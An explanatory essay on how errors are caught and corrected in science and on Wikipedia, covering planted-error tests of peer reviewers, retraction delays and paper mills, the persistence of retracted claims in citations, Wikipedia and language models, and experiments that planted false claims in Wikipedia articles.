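A test in machine learning gave a much lower figure. Nihar Shah, who studies peer review at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it in slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). Working with the organisers of a leading conference, Shah's team created a paper and three variants of it. Each variant had one major error in the main text, in what it presented as a key contribution. The conference's reviewers wrote 79 reviews. Kim and colleagues, citing Shah's survey of research on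 peer review, note that only one review identified an inserted flaw.

According to *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper's report of a talk by Shah, 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it sound, and one wrote that it "looks really fishy". These numbers add up to 74, so the breakdown is incomplete. If it is roughly right, the 19 are more worrying than the 54, because an editor who is told that a proof is sound has less reason to have it checked than one who is told nothing about it.

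The three errors ranged from blatant to extremely subtle. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, consistently found one of them, so subtlety alone can't explain the result. The difference between this test's results and the BMJ's probably has more to do with the task than with the reviewers. The BMJ's reviewers were looking for well-known faults in a standard type of study, while the conference's reviewers had to follow a new argument closely enough to see where it failed, probably with other papers due by the same deadline. Shah names generalisability as an important limitation, and because the test used a single base paper, it would be rash to treat 1 in 79 as the detection rate for the whole field.

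### Which changes to the procedure help

If training has little effect, a journal can change who reviews or what it asks reviewers to do. Cobo and colleagues tried both at *Medicina Clínica*. Every manuscript that passed the editors' screening went to two clinical referees. The researchers randomly assigned manuscripts to have a statistician as an additional reviewer, a reporting checklist for the clinical referees, both, or neither. Two evaluators who didn't know the assignments rated 115 of the manuscripts before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180 points.

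The manuscripts started at an average of 84.5 points. Those without a statistical referee gained 4.5 to 4.7 points during review, and those with one gained 9.1 to 11.3. Cobo and colleagues estimated that the statistician added 5.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). The checklist added 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The scale measures how well a paper reports its research, so a higher score doesn't prove that the results are correct. The manuscripts with a statistician also had three referees instead of two, so part of the gain may have come from having another reader.

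The checklist in that trial was only a suggestion, and nobody asked the referees whether they had used it. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of a more specific request. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should state, such as the planned sample size, so that readers can judge the work. Journals emailed referees ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to check each one and ask the authors for anything missing.

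In the first trial, which covered 243 published reports of randomised trials, papers adequately reported 69.3 percent of the items when referees had received the email and 66.6 percent when they hadn't. In the second, which covered 178 published plans for such trials, the figures were 46.1 and 45.6 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The totals were also strikingly low for final versions. Even when referees had received a list of ten items to look for, more than half were missing or inadequate in the average published plan.

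Bruce and colleagues combined 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review in medicine. Training did not improve referees' reports, and checklists did not improve the final manuscripts. Hiding the authors' identities made no difference to the reports. Telling referees that others would learn their names improved the reports slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, but also made referees less likely to recommend rejection. Adding a statistician had the largest benefit, at 0.58 standard deviations. That estimate comes from only two trials, both at *Medicina Clínica*, with 105 manuscripts in total.

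This is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is consistent with the idea that independent checks catch more errors. A referee who receives an email still has the same gaps in knowledge and the same amount of time to spend on the manuscript, while a statistician is likely to miss different things than two clinicians would.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, its organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of those papers both times. In a later analysis included in the NeurIPS slides, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence found little correlation between the two committees' average scores in the 2014 experiment.

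Disagreement on a quarter of the papers is a lot for a conference that rejects most submissions, because the committees can easily agree on many of the rejections. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they disagree on 24. Then each committee rejects 12 of the 25 papers that the other accepts, so about half of the conference programme would change if a different committee chose it. If both committees picked at random, they would differ on about 19 of the 25.

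These experiments measured committees' verdicts, not the errors they found. One committee may reject a correct paper because it seems dull, and both may accept a paper with a broken proof. Still, the results show that acceptance is not a precise measure of quality.

### Whether peer review works

Some of the harshest critics of peer review have been journal editors. Smith (2006), who had edited the BMJ for years and helped run the experiment on training, wrote in *Peer review* that the system's "defects are easier to identify than its attributes". Houghton recounts a remark by Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, that no regulator would approve peer review if it were a drug. Aczel et al. (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, add months of delay to the complaints, but also argue that reviewing helps scientists keep up with their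 field and holds a scientific community together.

Manuscripts have several referees, and three independent ones who each detect 30 percent of errors would together find 66 percent. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easy for everyone to notice and others are hard for everyone. Suppose each referee has a 60 percent chance of noticing three of nine errors and a 15 percent chance of noticing the other six. Each would still find 30 percent on average, but three together would find only 57 percent. None of these experiments reports what real groups of referees catch together, although this could apparently be calculated from the BMJ's reviews. Adding referees also helps little when the individual detection rate is very low. At a rate of one in 79, three referees would have less than a 4 percent chance of catching a given error.

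Mistakes in published papers give some idea of what a whole group of reviewers can miss. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and journals, and reports an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025. Human experts checked a sample of 316 flagged mistakes and confirmed 83 percent. Most were minor, and the count doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers had already caught.

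Another defence is that authors take more care because they expect referees to read their work. This is plausible, and if true, planted-error experiments would not measure part of the benefit, since careful authors remove errors before any referee sees them. There seems to be no direct evidence for it. A test would need authors who knew that nobody would review their manuscripts, and journals are reluctant to publish on those terms. Cobo and colleagues make a similar point about the missing comparison between reviewed and unreviewed papers.

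The claim that peer review improves manuscripts has better support. *Does peer review identify the best papers?* cites Goodman and colleagues (1994), who found that manuscripts improved between submission and publication. At *Medicina Clínica*, even manuscripts with ordinary clinical review gained about 4.5 points. But without an unreviewed group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the referees and how much the authors and editors would have made anyway.

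Some evidence also suggests that referees help journals choose which papers to publish. The manuscripts that *Medicina Clínica* rejected after review had scored 15 points lower at submission than those it accepted. Li and Agha (2015), whom *Does peer review identify the best papers?* also cites, found that reviewers' scores predicted later impact, but they studied grant applications rather than journal manuscripts. The BMJ experiment supports this defence more than its detection rate suggests, because referees can stop a bad paper without finding most of its errors. About three-quarters of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper after finding, on average, two of its nine major errors.

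If referees miss most of the errors in a paper that deserves to be published, however, most of those errors reach print. Rejecting a bad paper doesn't correct it either. Its authors can send it to another journal, whose referees usually won't see the earlier reports and may notice two other errors, or none.

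## Retraction: correcting published papers and spreading the correction

An error that gets past referees stays in the scientific literature until someone finds it and persuades the journal to publish a notice correcting or withdrawing the paper. By then, other papers, Wikipedia articles and AI systems may have repeated it.

### How a published error gets corrected

Suppose a journal publishes the study of rust in the Ostley Bridge with the gauge reading of 14 still entered as 4. Another engineer, who has measured the same girders, thinks the average is too low. The engineer can write to the authors, send the journal a letter, or comment on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, often under pseudonyms. The engineer could also measure the girders again and publish the result, but readers would then have two conflicting papers and no ruling on which was right.

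The journal's editor decides whether to correct or retract a paper, usually after asking the authors to explain. If someone suspects fraud, the authors' university investigates who was responsible and whether they meant to deceive. According to *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a correction fixes a smaller mistake without invalidating the study, an expression of concern warns readers while an investigation continues, and a retraction withdraws the paper. For example, if a paper about a bridge includes a wrong reading that only shifts an average slightly, a correction is enough. If the paper concludes that the bridge is safe and the conclusion depends on that reading, the journal should retract it. If the authors can't find their original readings, the journal can publish an expression of concern until the university finishes investigating.

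Volunteers find many of the errors. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Bishop expected 10 to 20 percent of them to have PubPeer comments from before the retraction or withdrawal, but found that 58 percent did. Ten people together had made the first comments on 27 percent of the papers.

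Heavily cited papers attract more scrutiny than most, but Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) gives figures for papers of all kinds. Journals have retracted 59,843 papers since PubPeer opened in October 2012. By PubPeer's count, 20,784 of them, or about 35 percent, had comments on the site before they were retracted, though the comments didn't necessarily cause the retractions.

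### How many papers journals retract, and how quickly

The most widely used list of retractions is the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that reports on them. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) gives a total of 55,000 retractions in February 2025, and by November 2026 the database held over 68,000. The number of retractions per year varies a lot because publishers often retract papers in large batches. The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* shows a spike of almost 8,000 in the health and life sciences in 2023. The *2025 Annual report* of RetractBASE, a Spanish database, counts 6,844 retraction notices in 2025, 18.5 percent fewer than in 2024.

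Retractions are still rare. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026) puts the current rate at around 0.2 percent of papers and contrasts it with estimates that 40 to more than 80 percent of the literature is unreliable. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because not every paper with an unreliable result deserves retraction. An honest study with too few participants, for example, may have reached a wrong result by chance. But even if only one paper in 50 deserved retraction, journals would be retracting only a tenth of the papers that did.

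Retraction typically comes about 2.4 years after publication, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Nature*. Nobody knows how much of that time passes after the journal learns of the problem, because journals don't usually disclose when they were told. The median time from the first PubPeer comment to retraction is 10 months, which gives a partial answer.

That median covers only papers that journals eventually retracted. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, studied 2,213 papers that PubPeer users had flagged for sharing images with other papers. Journals had retracted only 34.1 percent of them. The median wait for this group can't be calculated until half the papers have been retracted.

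Some delays are hard to excuse. A BMJ Group journal retracted a paper on stents nine years after a journalist raised concerns. A Lancet journal took nearly two years to retract a COVID-19 paper even though its own authors had requested a correction (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025).

### Why corrections take so long

According to Bishop, publishers may hesitate to retract a paper because a retraction may damage their reputation, the authors may sue, and checking the complaint takes staff time. An editor who waits for a university to finish a misconduct inquiry may wait years. Authors also have reason to resist, because colleagues often take a retraction as a sign of fraud even when the mistake was honest.

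People who report errors gain little from it. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, calls correction a public good, because everyone benefits from an accurate record but "almost nobody is rewarded for producing the correction". Critics may even have to fight for credit. In Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction*, the study's corresponding author acknowledges that the critics prompted the team to check its synthetic songs. Critics also risk being taken to court for defamation. In one case, a Swiss court cleared the critic and awarded him legal costs.

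In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies proposed deadlines for editors reviewing complaints about papers. When a complaint concerns a single paper, it reportedly wants editors to finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. Current guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, asks only for a "timely" response. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* also recommends that editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from the university's inquiry into who is to blame. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because an editor can establish that the Ostley gauge readings don't support the conclusion without knowing whether someone mistyped a number or invented it.

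The committee's own report needed correcting before its release. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that some references had the wrong first names for authors, although the report had already been through a citation check. The Academies postponed publication from 19 to 24 November and rechecked every reference. Few journals could correct a paper that quickly, but the Academies controlled the whole document and nobody disputed the error.

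### Whether science corrects itself without retractions

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that nothing guarantees the correction of a false result. It can stand indefinitely if nobody tests it, and in many fields few researchers repeat earlier studies because journals and universities prefer new findings. A biased replication can make things worse by appearing to confirm the false result.

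Researchers sometimes change their minds when earlier findings are tested. A 2009 paper reported that acidified seawater altered the behaviour of clownfish. In 2020 a group that included the fish ecologist Sandra Binning reported in *Nature* that ocean acidification did not impair the behaviour of coral reef fish. Two years later, Clements and colleagues found that the effects reported across the field had shrunk from very large in the early studies to negligible in recent ones. Some of them had also worked on the failed replication in 2020, so their analysis was not fully independent, but it drew on data from many laboratories. The 2009 paper was not retracted until November 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Third retraction for former marine ecologist could ‘reopen wounds’* (2026).

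Specialists in fish behaviour therefore had good reason to doubt the result years before the journal withdrew it. Outsiders were less likely to know this, because they would have had to read the later studies and the 2009 paper carried no notice pointing to them.

Being right early doesn't guarantee influence either. Hu describes how the chemist Justus von Liebig promoted the theory that protein powers muscles and in 1865 began selling a meat extract based on that theory. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, measured the nitrogen they excreted, and concluded that fats and carbohydrates had supplied the energy. Later studies supported their conclusion, but Liebig's ideas still shaped research and diets for decades. Ioannidis seems right that correction is not automatic, and these cases suggest that even successful criticism can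 take a long time to reach the people who rely on a claim.

### Paper mills

The procedure described so far assumes most authors are trying to get things right. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Richardson and colleagues compiled 32,786 suspected examples from experts' lists. The annual number of suspected mill papers has doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retractions and every 15 years for all papers. If those rates held for six years, annual numbers would grow 16-fold for suspected mill papers, about 3.5-fold for retractions and about 1.3-fold for all papers.

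These rates depend on what people have looked for. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain some of the apparent growth, but they note that experts think most mill papers remain undetected. The retraction trend is uncertain too, because their data ended in early 2024, soon after the 2023 spike, and notices fell in 2025. The direction still seems clear, since suspected mill papers already outnumber retractions each year.

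Some mills may also have help from editors inside journals, who are not an independent check if they cooperate with authors. At *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor responsible for each paper, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors with suspicious patterns, such as accepting unusually many papers that the journal later retracted. These editors had handled 1.3 percent of its papers but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. The way the researchers chose the editors explains part of that imbalance, but it less easily explains why 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted.

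### One retracted trial, eleven years later

In 2005 the medical journal *Chest* published a randomised trial of omega-3 fatty acids in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition that makes breathing difficult. Patients who took omega-3s apparently had less inflammation and could exercise more. The journal retracted the paper in October 2008, after the authors' university found that one of them had falsified data.

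Schneider and colleagues, whose study Hu cites, tracked citations of the paper through the end of 2019. Of the 112 works they could read that cited it after the retraction, 107 (96 percent) didn't mention the retraction. Three of the five that did were articles by members of the research team itself, so only two came from unconnected authors.

The claim also spread to works that did not cite the trial directly. An Irish nutrition shop advised athletes that omega-3 fats might help them recover from illness, partly because COPD patients sometimes receive them. The shop cited a review that cited the retracted trial. Schneider and colleagues examined 152 works that, like the shop's page, cited a paper describing the trial's methods or results. They judged that 23 might have passed on misinformation, and 18 of those relied on a single review article.

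Hu overstates the finding by saying that the trial's claims spread into thousands of such second-generation works. The researchers counted 2,542 works that cited something citing the trial, but most may have used those sources for unrelated points. In the more exposed group that the researchers read, the claims had spread to about 15 percent of the works.

The trial is also an extreme case. No one had published another trial with the same aims, so researchers who wanted evidence on the question had nothing better to cite. Retraction usually reduces citations. Furman and colleagues compared 677 retracted biomedical papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals and found that the retracted ones received 65 percent fewer citations. But Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of one author's trials, published in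 65 journals, in which notices made no difference. Jodi Schneider, who led the omega-3 study, doubted that this result would apply to other authors' papers.

### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors don't face a journal's delays and can change a page within minutes, but they first have to learn that a journal has retracted a paper the page cites. Shi and colleagues matched the Retraction Watch database against English Wikipedia and found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers, on 900 pages. Editors had added 608 of the citations before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning it in the text. The researchers call these 845 citations, or 71.6 percent of the total, problematic.

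That percentage overstates the problem on Wikipedia at any one time, because it includes citations that editors later fixed. By October 2024, when the researchers collected their data, editors had removed 464 of the 845 and added a warning beside another 103. The remaining 278 were about a quarter of all the citations in the study.

Corrections were slow, though, with a median time of 1,344 days (nearly four years) from the retraction or the citation's addition to Wikipedia, whichever came later. Unlike PubPeer's median, this estimate accounts for citations that nobody had yet corrected. It excludes 81 citations that editors had dealt with before the journal retracted the paper, so it omits some of Wikipedia's earliest corrections.

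The field made a large difference. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* gives these medians:

| Field of the retracted paper | Median time to correction on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 228 days |
| Health sciences | 1,846 days (about 5 years) |
| Life sciences | 2,720 days (about 7.4 years) |

Corrections were faster on pages with more editors and for papers that were free to read. They were slower for papers with many academic citations, perhaps because editors hesitated to challenge well-known work. The study was observational, so it can't show that any of these features caused the difference.

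A program called RetractionBot checks Wikipedia's references against the Retraction Watch database and adds a warning about any retracted paper to the reference list. Shi and colleagues didn't count these warnings as corrections, because many readers never look at the list. Readers who do may learn of a retraction long before an editor changes the text. But a sentence that relies on a retracted paper can look sound, and an editor still has to decide whether to delete it, rewrite it or find another source.

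Laura Kurek, a researcher who studies Wikipedia, told Retraction Watch that the site "eventually gets it right" and that retracted papers make up less than 0.1 percent of the scientific papers it cites. Shi replied that the low percentage reflects how rarely journals retract papers, not how well Wikipedia avoids bad ones. Shi's point is stronger for judging correction, because the pages that matter are those that need repair, and half of them stay uncorrected for years.

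### What models know about retractions

A language model may be trained on both a paper and its retraction notice without connecting the two. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this on 161 retracted papers that had attracted unusual attention online. Journals had retracted them all before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open-weight models, running offline, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18 percent of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16 percent, and DeepSeek R1 12 percent. The figures would probably have been even lower for less famous papers.

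Asking all three models would help less than one might expect, because they tended to miss the same retractions. All three missed 125 papers, leaving 22 percent that at least one model recognised. If their misses had been independent, that figure would have been about 39 percent. Thelwall suggests that their training data overlapped.

The models rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted. Given only the titles and abstracts of ordinary papers, they made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. But retractions are so rare that false claims could still outnumber correct ones. Among 10,000 ordinary papers, about 20 of them retracted, a model that recognised 15 percent of the retractions and made false claims at the same rate as in the test would flag three papers correctly and about six wrongly. Some false claims in the test included invented details, such as a complete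 retraction notice from a journal that had not published the paper.

Many of the wrong answers included the explanation that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so the models seem to have relied on the text they were given. That could make the problem easier to fix if someone supplies each paper's retraction status, which an assistant that searches the web could look up. Thelwall didn't test such assistants, so the results don't show how often they check.

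Searching for a paper doesn't always reveal that it has been retracted. In 2020 Schneider and colleagues searched 12 databases and other platforms for the title of the omega-3 trial. The retraction notice appeared above the paper on only four of them. On ScienceDirect, run by the publisher Elsevier, the paper came first and the notice was result 82 of 194, so an assistant that read only the first page of results would have missed it. Some platforms may have improved since then.

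### Synthetic consensus and machine-readable notices

In an August 2026 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Hu argues that AI worsens the spread of errors. He uses the term "synthetic consensus" for a claim that seems credible because many sources repeat it, rather than because anyone has tested it independently. People reuse the claim without checking the evidence, and it then appears in sources such as reviews, textbooks, databases and AI systems. Each new use makes it look better established, which encourages further use.

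According to Hu, this happens because retracted findings persist, paper mills add fake papers faster than editors can remove them, and language models repeat both. He also cites work by Shumailov and colleagues on model collapse, the damage done when developers indiscriminately train new models on the output of older ones. Rare material appears less often in each round of output, so later models lose it and their text becomes less varied.

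Good evidence supports the first two parts of the argument, but the third is more speculative. The omega-3 claim spread through human authors, mostly before language models were in wide use, and Hu offers no measured case in which AI turned a retracted claim into an apparent consensus. Model collapse is a different problem, since losing rare material doesn't by itself make a false claim more believable, but it could make matters worse if the rare material includes corrections. For example, a model might process one retraction notice for the omega-3 trial and 107 works that cite the trial without a warning.

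Hu wants corrections to spread as effectively as the claims they correct. Parts of such a system already exist. Crossmark is a button on papers that shows whether the publisher has updated or retracted them. The Retraction Watch database is now part of Crossref, which registers papers' permanent identifiers, so programs can look up a paper's status. NISO, a US standards organisation, has published recommendations on how to communicate retractions. Hu admits that publishers have adopted these tools unevenly and that AI models mostly remain outside the system. He has a stake in the approach because he helps run two industry initiatives on these problems, but he claims only modest progress.

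Machine-readable notices work when a program checks them and a person follows up. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses the Retraction Watch data to flag retracted trials in its database. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports that an extension of this effort has found dozens of Cochrane reviews that include retracted trials, and that these will now get closer scrutiny.

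A developer could use the database to remove retracted papers from a model's training text, but other texts that repeat the papers' claims would remain, and the model would not reflect retractions published after training. An assistant that looks up each paper in the database as it answers would have current information if the publisher had reported the retraction. This seems the more promising use, and it requires little new technology.

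It would still miss claims that have become separated from their source. If a model states from memory that omega-3 fats help people with COPD, there is no cited paper to look up. Even a reference may not be enough. A program that checked the Irish shop's advice to athletes would have looked up the review the shop cited, not the retracted trial. To find the problem, the program would also have to check the review's references and work out whether the advice depended on the retracted trial.

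## Wikipedia: open editing, public history and the response to AI text

A journal may take years to correct a paper, because an editor has to investigate and the authors may object. On Wikipedia, almost any reader who notices an error can fix it at once, though it is just as easy to introduce one. Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on software and volunteers to find the bad ones afterwards.

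### The checks a false edit has to pass

Suppose Wikipedia's article on the Ostley Bridge gives the correct opening year, 1889, and an anonymous visitor changes it to 1887. Before saving the edit, the software checks it against edit filters, rules that volunteers write to block or tag suspicious changes. A filter might stop a newcomer from blanking a page or adding an obscenity, but a change of one digit will usually get through.

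Bots check the edit next. ClueBot NG, the best-known anti-vandalism bot on English Wikipedia, uses machine learning to score new edits. It reverts those that most resemble past vandalism, often within seconds, but it doesn't check facts such as when a bridge opened.

The edit also appears on a public list of recent changes, where volunteers compare the old and new text side by side. They have many edits to check, so they mostly remove those that are clearly bad at a glance. An unexplained change of date might look suspicious to one volunteer and like a correction to another.

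Editors can also add a page to a watchlist, which notifies them whenever someone changes it. According to KQED's *Wikipedia Thinks It Has Facebook Beat on Fake News*, almost a thousand editors watch the page on HIV/AIDS. People who watch a page are more likely to know the subject than editors scanning the list of recent changes. But a page about a minor bridge may have only one watcher, who stopped editing years ago.

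A later reader who doubts the date can change it back, or add a "citation needed" tag to warn other readers without deciding who is right. Wikipedia requires published sources for its claims, so an editor can cite the newspaper report from May 1889 but not their own memory of a plaque. This rule lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing on which of them is the expert.

If the visitor keeps restoring 1887, the editors are supposed to discuss it on the article's talk page. They can also ask for help on a noticeboard, where uninvolved people can give their opinion. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can block the visitor or protect the page so that only established editors can change it.

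Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* describes a dispute of this kind over Canadian politics. A user called VirtualVisionary kept restoring contentious material that three others kept removing. One of them warned VirtualVisionary to seek agreement on the talk page first or face a block, and VirtualVisionary deleted the warnings.

Most of these checks respond to how an edit looks or how its author behaves, so the filters, bots and patrollers have little to detect when a polite visitor makes a single edit that changes one date.

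### Why repairs are cheap

Wikipedia's software keeps the earlier versions of each page and shows who changed what and when. Undoing an edit takes a click or two. A vandal may spend five minutes writing a false paragraph that an editor removes in five seconds, so persistent vandalism is rarely worth the effort. In *Editors, sources and the go back button*, Avieson credits this editorial structure with helping Wikipedia to block misinformation about COVID-19 while Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled.

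The public history can also lead editors from one bad edit to others, because an editor who catches the false date can open a list of everything else the visitor has changed. Newsrooms can do the same with an unreliable reporter or AI tool only if they have kept records, but Wikipedia's software keeps such records automatically. For older errors, a tool called WikiBlame finds the edit that introduced a particular phrase.

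None of this helps until someone notices the error and works out the right answer. An editor who is wrong can also revert a change just as easily as one who is right.

Some editions of Wikipedia review edits before most readers see them. German Wikipedia introduced a system called Flagged Revisions in 2008. Readers normally see the latest version that an experienced editor has approved, while newcomers' changes wait in a queue. English Wikipedia uses a similar system only on selected pages. Most readers never see vandalism that reviewers reject, so removing it quickly matters less.

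The disadvantage is that good edits wait too. If newcomers made 5,000 edits a day and the average wait was two days, 10,000 edits would be waiting at any time, including some corrections. If the retired engineer was new to Wikipedia and changed 1887 back to 1889, readers would keep seeing the wrong year until a reviewer approved the change. Reviewers on German Wikipedia mainly look for obvious vandalism, so they might also approve a plausible false date.

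### Planted errors on Wikipedia

Several people have tested these checks by adding false claims to real articles. Alexander Halavais, then an assistant professor, expected obscure errors to stay up for some time. According to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*, his false claims included an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* and four years in Syracuse, New York, for the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. Volunteers removed them all within three hours and told Halavais off. A report in The Chronicle of Higher Education, which Jerz quotes, credits the removals to editors who regularly checked the list of recent changes.

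Halavais seems to have posted the errors close together. An editor who spotted one could have found the others in the same user's edit history, so the result may reflect one lucky discovery more than several separate ones.

*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) describes a test in November and December 2007 in which the philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to reduce this effect. Magnus added small false claims, or "fibs", to articles about philosophers and spread them out to make them harder to connect with each other. Magnus lists all 36 in *Fibs in Wikipedia*. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 and marked three as needing a citation, leaving the other 18 alone.

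| Article | False claim | What editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Søren Kierkegaard | A wild dog mauled him as a boy | Removed it after 2 minutes |
| Boethius | He lost two fingers in a childhood accident | Removed it after 21 hours |
| Nicolas Malebranche | The philosopher Pierre Gassendi was his tutor | Asked for a citation after 45 hours |
| Immanuel Kant | Friends passed around his much-admired poetry | Nothing |
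| J.M.E. McTaggart | He owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose | Nothing |

Strange claims didn't always go first. McTaggart's sword survived, while an editor removed a dull claim that the philosopher Norman Malcolm had grown orchids.

The fib about orchids was probably removed because of who had added it. The editor who removed it undid Magnus's changes to three articles in a row, including one that said the philosopher Thomas Hill Green had written to "Victoria Regina". Magnus had put another letter to "Victoria Regina" in the article on Friedrich Nietzsche, a far more famous philosopher, and nobody removed it. Three editors made at least nine of the 15 removals. Many of the removals therefore seem to have come from editors tracing one fib to another, even when Magnus tried to hide the links between them.

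Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* reports a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. Including the fibs that nobody dealt with, the median time to removal was more than 48 hours.

Chance also played a part. Almost 52 hours after Magnus added a fib to an article about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen, a vandal filled part of the article with obscene nonsense. An editor undid the vandalism and two minutes later marked the fib as needing a citation, presumably after reading the surrounding text. Without the vandalism, the fib might have stayed much longer.

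Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although both Wikipedia and its community had changed. Better bots therefore seem to have made little difference to this kind of error, perhaps because they mostly catch edits that look like vandalism and miss calmly worded false claims, such as one about Kant's poetry.

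Gregory Kohs reported much worse results in 2015, in a post quoted by Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist [Read Responsibly]*. Kohs had added false information to 30 articles, and in 63 percent of cases it lasted for weeks or months. In one article, he wrote that testers of an early paper-bag machine had lost two thumbs and a toe to its blade. In another, he wrote that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock.

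These results conflict less than they seem to. Magnus watched for two days and Kohs for much longer, yet a majority of Kohs's errors survived. This suggests that an error that survives its first few days may remain for a long time. After those first days, it has dropped down the list of recent changes, and people watching the page have either missed it or accepted it.

The choice of articles probably mattered too. In another paper, Magnus describes asking people to compare entries from Wikipedia and Britannica without knowing which was which. One respondent called an entry on bioethics "just bizarre", and another thought the one on phenomenology was exemplary. Magnus concludes that it is a mistake to treat all Wikipedia articles as a single population. A correction rate for articles on philosophers may not apply to those on hiking tours or packaging machinery, and none of these experiments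 used a random sample of articles.

Popular pages may have more watchers, but their readers seem to correct very little. Three of Kohs's errors, including the thumbs and the volcanic rock, had more than 125,000 views between them. If even one view in 10,000 had led to a correction, there would have been about 12 corrections. Kohs chose these examples because they had survived, so the usual rate of correction is probably higher, but high traffic didn't guarantee that anyone would fix a page.

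Kohs then began removing the errors and had fixed eight of the 30 articles when an administrator blocked the account. Another editor started putting the falsehoods back, on the principle that editors should undo a blocked user's edits on sight. The rule is sensible when a blocked user has been adding false claims, but Kohs was removing them, and the editor apparently didn't check the facts before undoing the edits.

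### Whether researchers should plant errors

Planting errors on Wikipedia is harder to justify than planting them in manuscripts. Most of the BMJ's reviewers had agreed to take part, and the faulty papers were used only in the experiment. Wikipedia's readers had not agreed to take part, and its volunteers spent their free time removing the planted errors. Magnus limited the harm by choosing trivial claims about dead philosophers. Kohs left errors up for more than six weeks and then needed help to remove them.

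The risk has probably grown, because false claims can now spread faster. Sage Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and academics edit Wikipedia. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), Ross warns that AI makes it easier to write promotional text in a neutral, encyclopedic tone. Chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, so even obscure articles have become targets for manipulation. A researcher who deleted a fib after two days might find that a chatbot had already repeated it.

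Researchers could avoid most of these problems by studying errors already on Wikipedia. Shi and colleagues did this by measuring how long citations to retracted papers stayed in its articles. Their method works only when doubtful claims can be identified from an outside list, such as a database of retractions, and no such list exists for the opening dates of bridges.

### Long-lived hoaxes and circular sourcing

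Some false articles have lasted much longer than any experiment. In May 2005 a prankster trying to fool a co-worker wrote that John Seigenthaler, an American journalist, had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Editors didn't remove the claim until October. According to Wikipedia's list of controversies, it stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for another three weeks.

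A hoax about the electric toaster lasted more than a decade on Wikipedia. Inverse reports that in 2011 an anonymous prankster credited the invention to a university friend, Alan MacMasters, and added a made-up history and a doctored photograph. The hoax is also an example of circular sourcing, often called "citogenesis" after an xkcd comic. Someone adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a citation, a journalist repeats it in an article, and a later editor cites that article as the source.

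After the first step, everyone involved may be acting in good faith. The editor who adds the citation is following Wikipedia's rules, but makes the article worse because the false claim now looks sourced. More sources don't help if they all copied Wikipedia. The toaster story began as a joke, and if ten newspapers copied it from Wikipedia, they would still amount to one source.

Wikipedia's public history is a partial remedy because it records when each claim first appeared, so an editor can check whether the cited article is older or newer. If the claim that the Ostley Bridge opened in 1887 appeared on Wikipedia in March and the earliest source for it dates from June, the source may have copied it from Wikipedia. An older source, such as an 1889 newspaper, would rule this out. The check takes a few minutes, but an editor has to be suspicious enough to do it.

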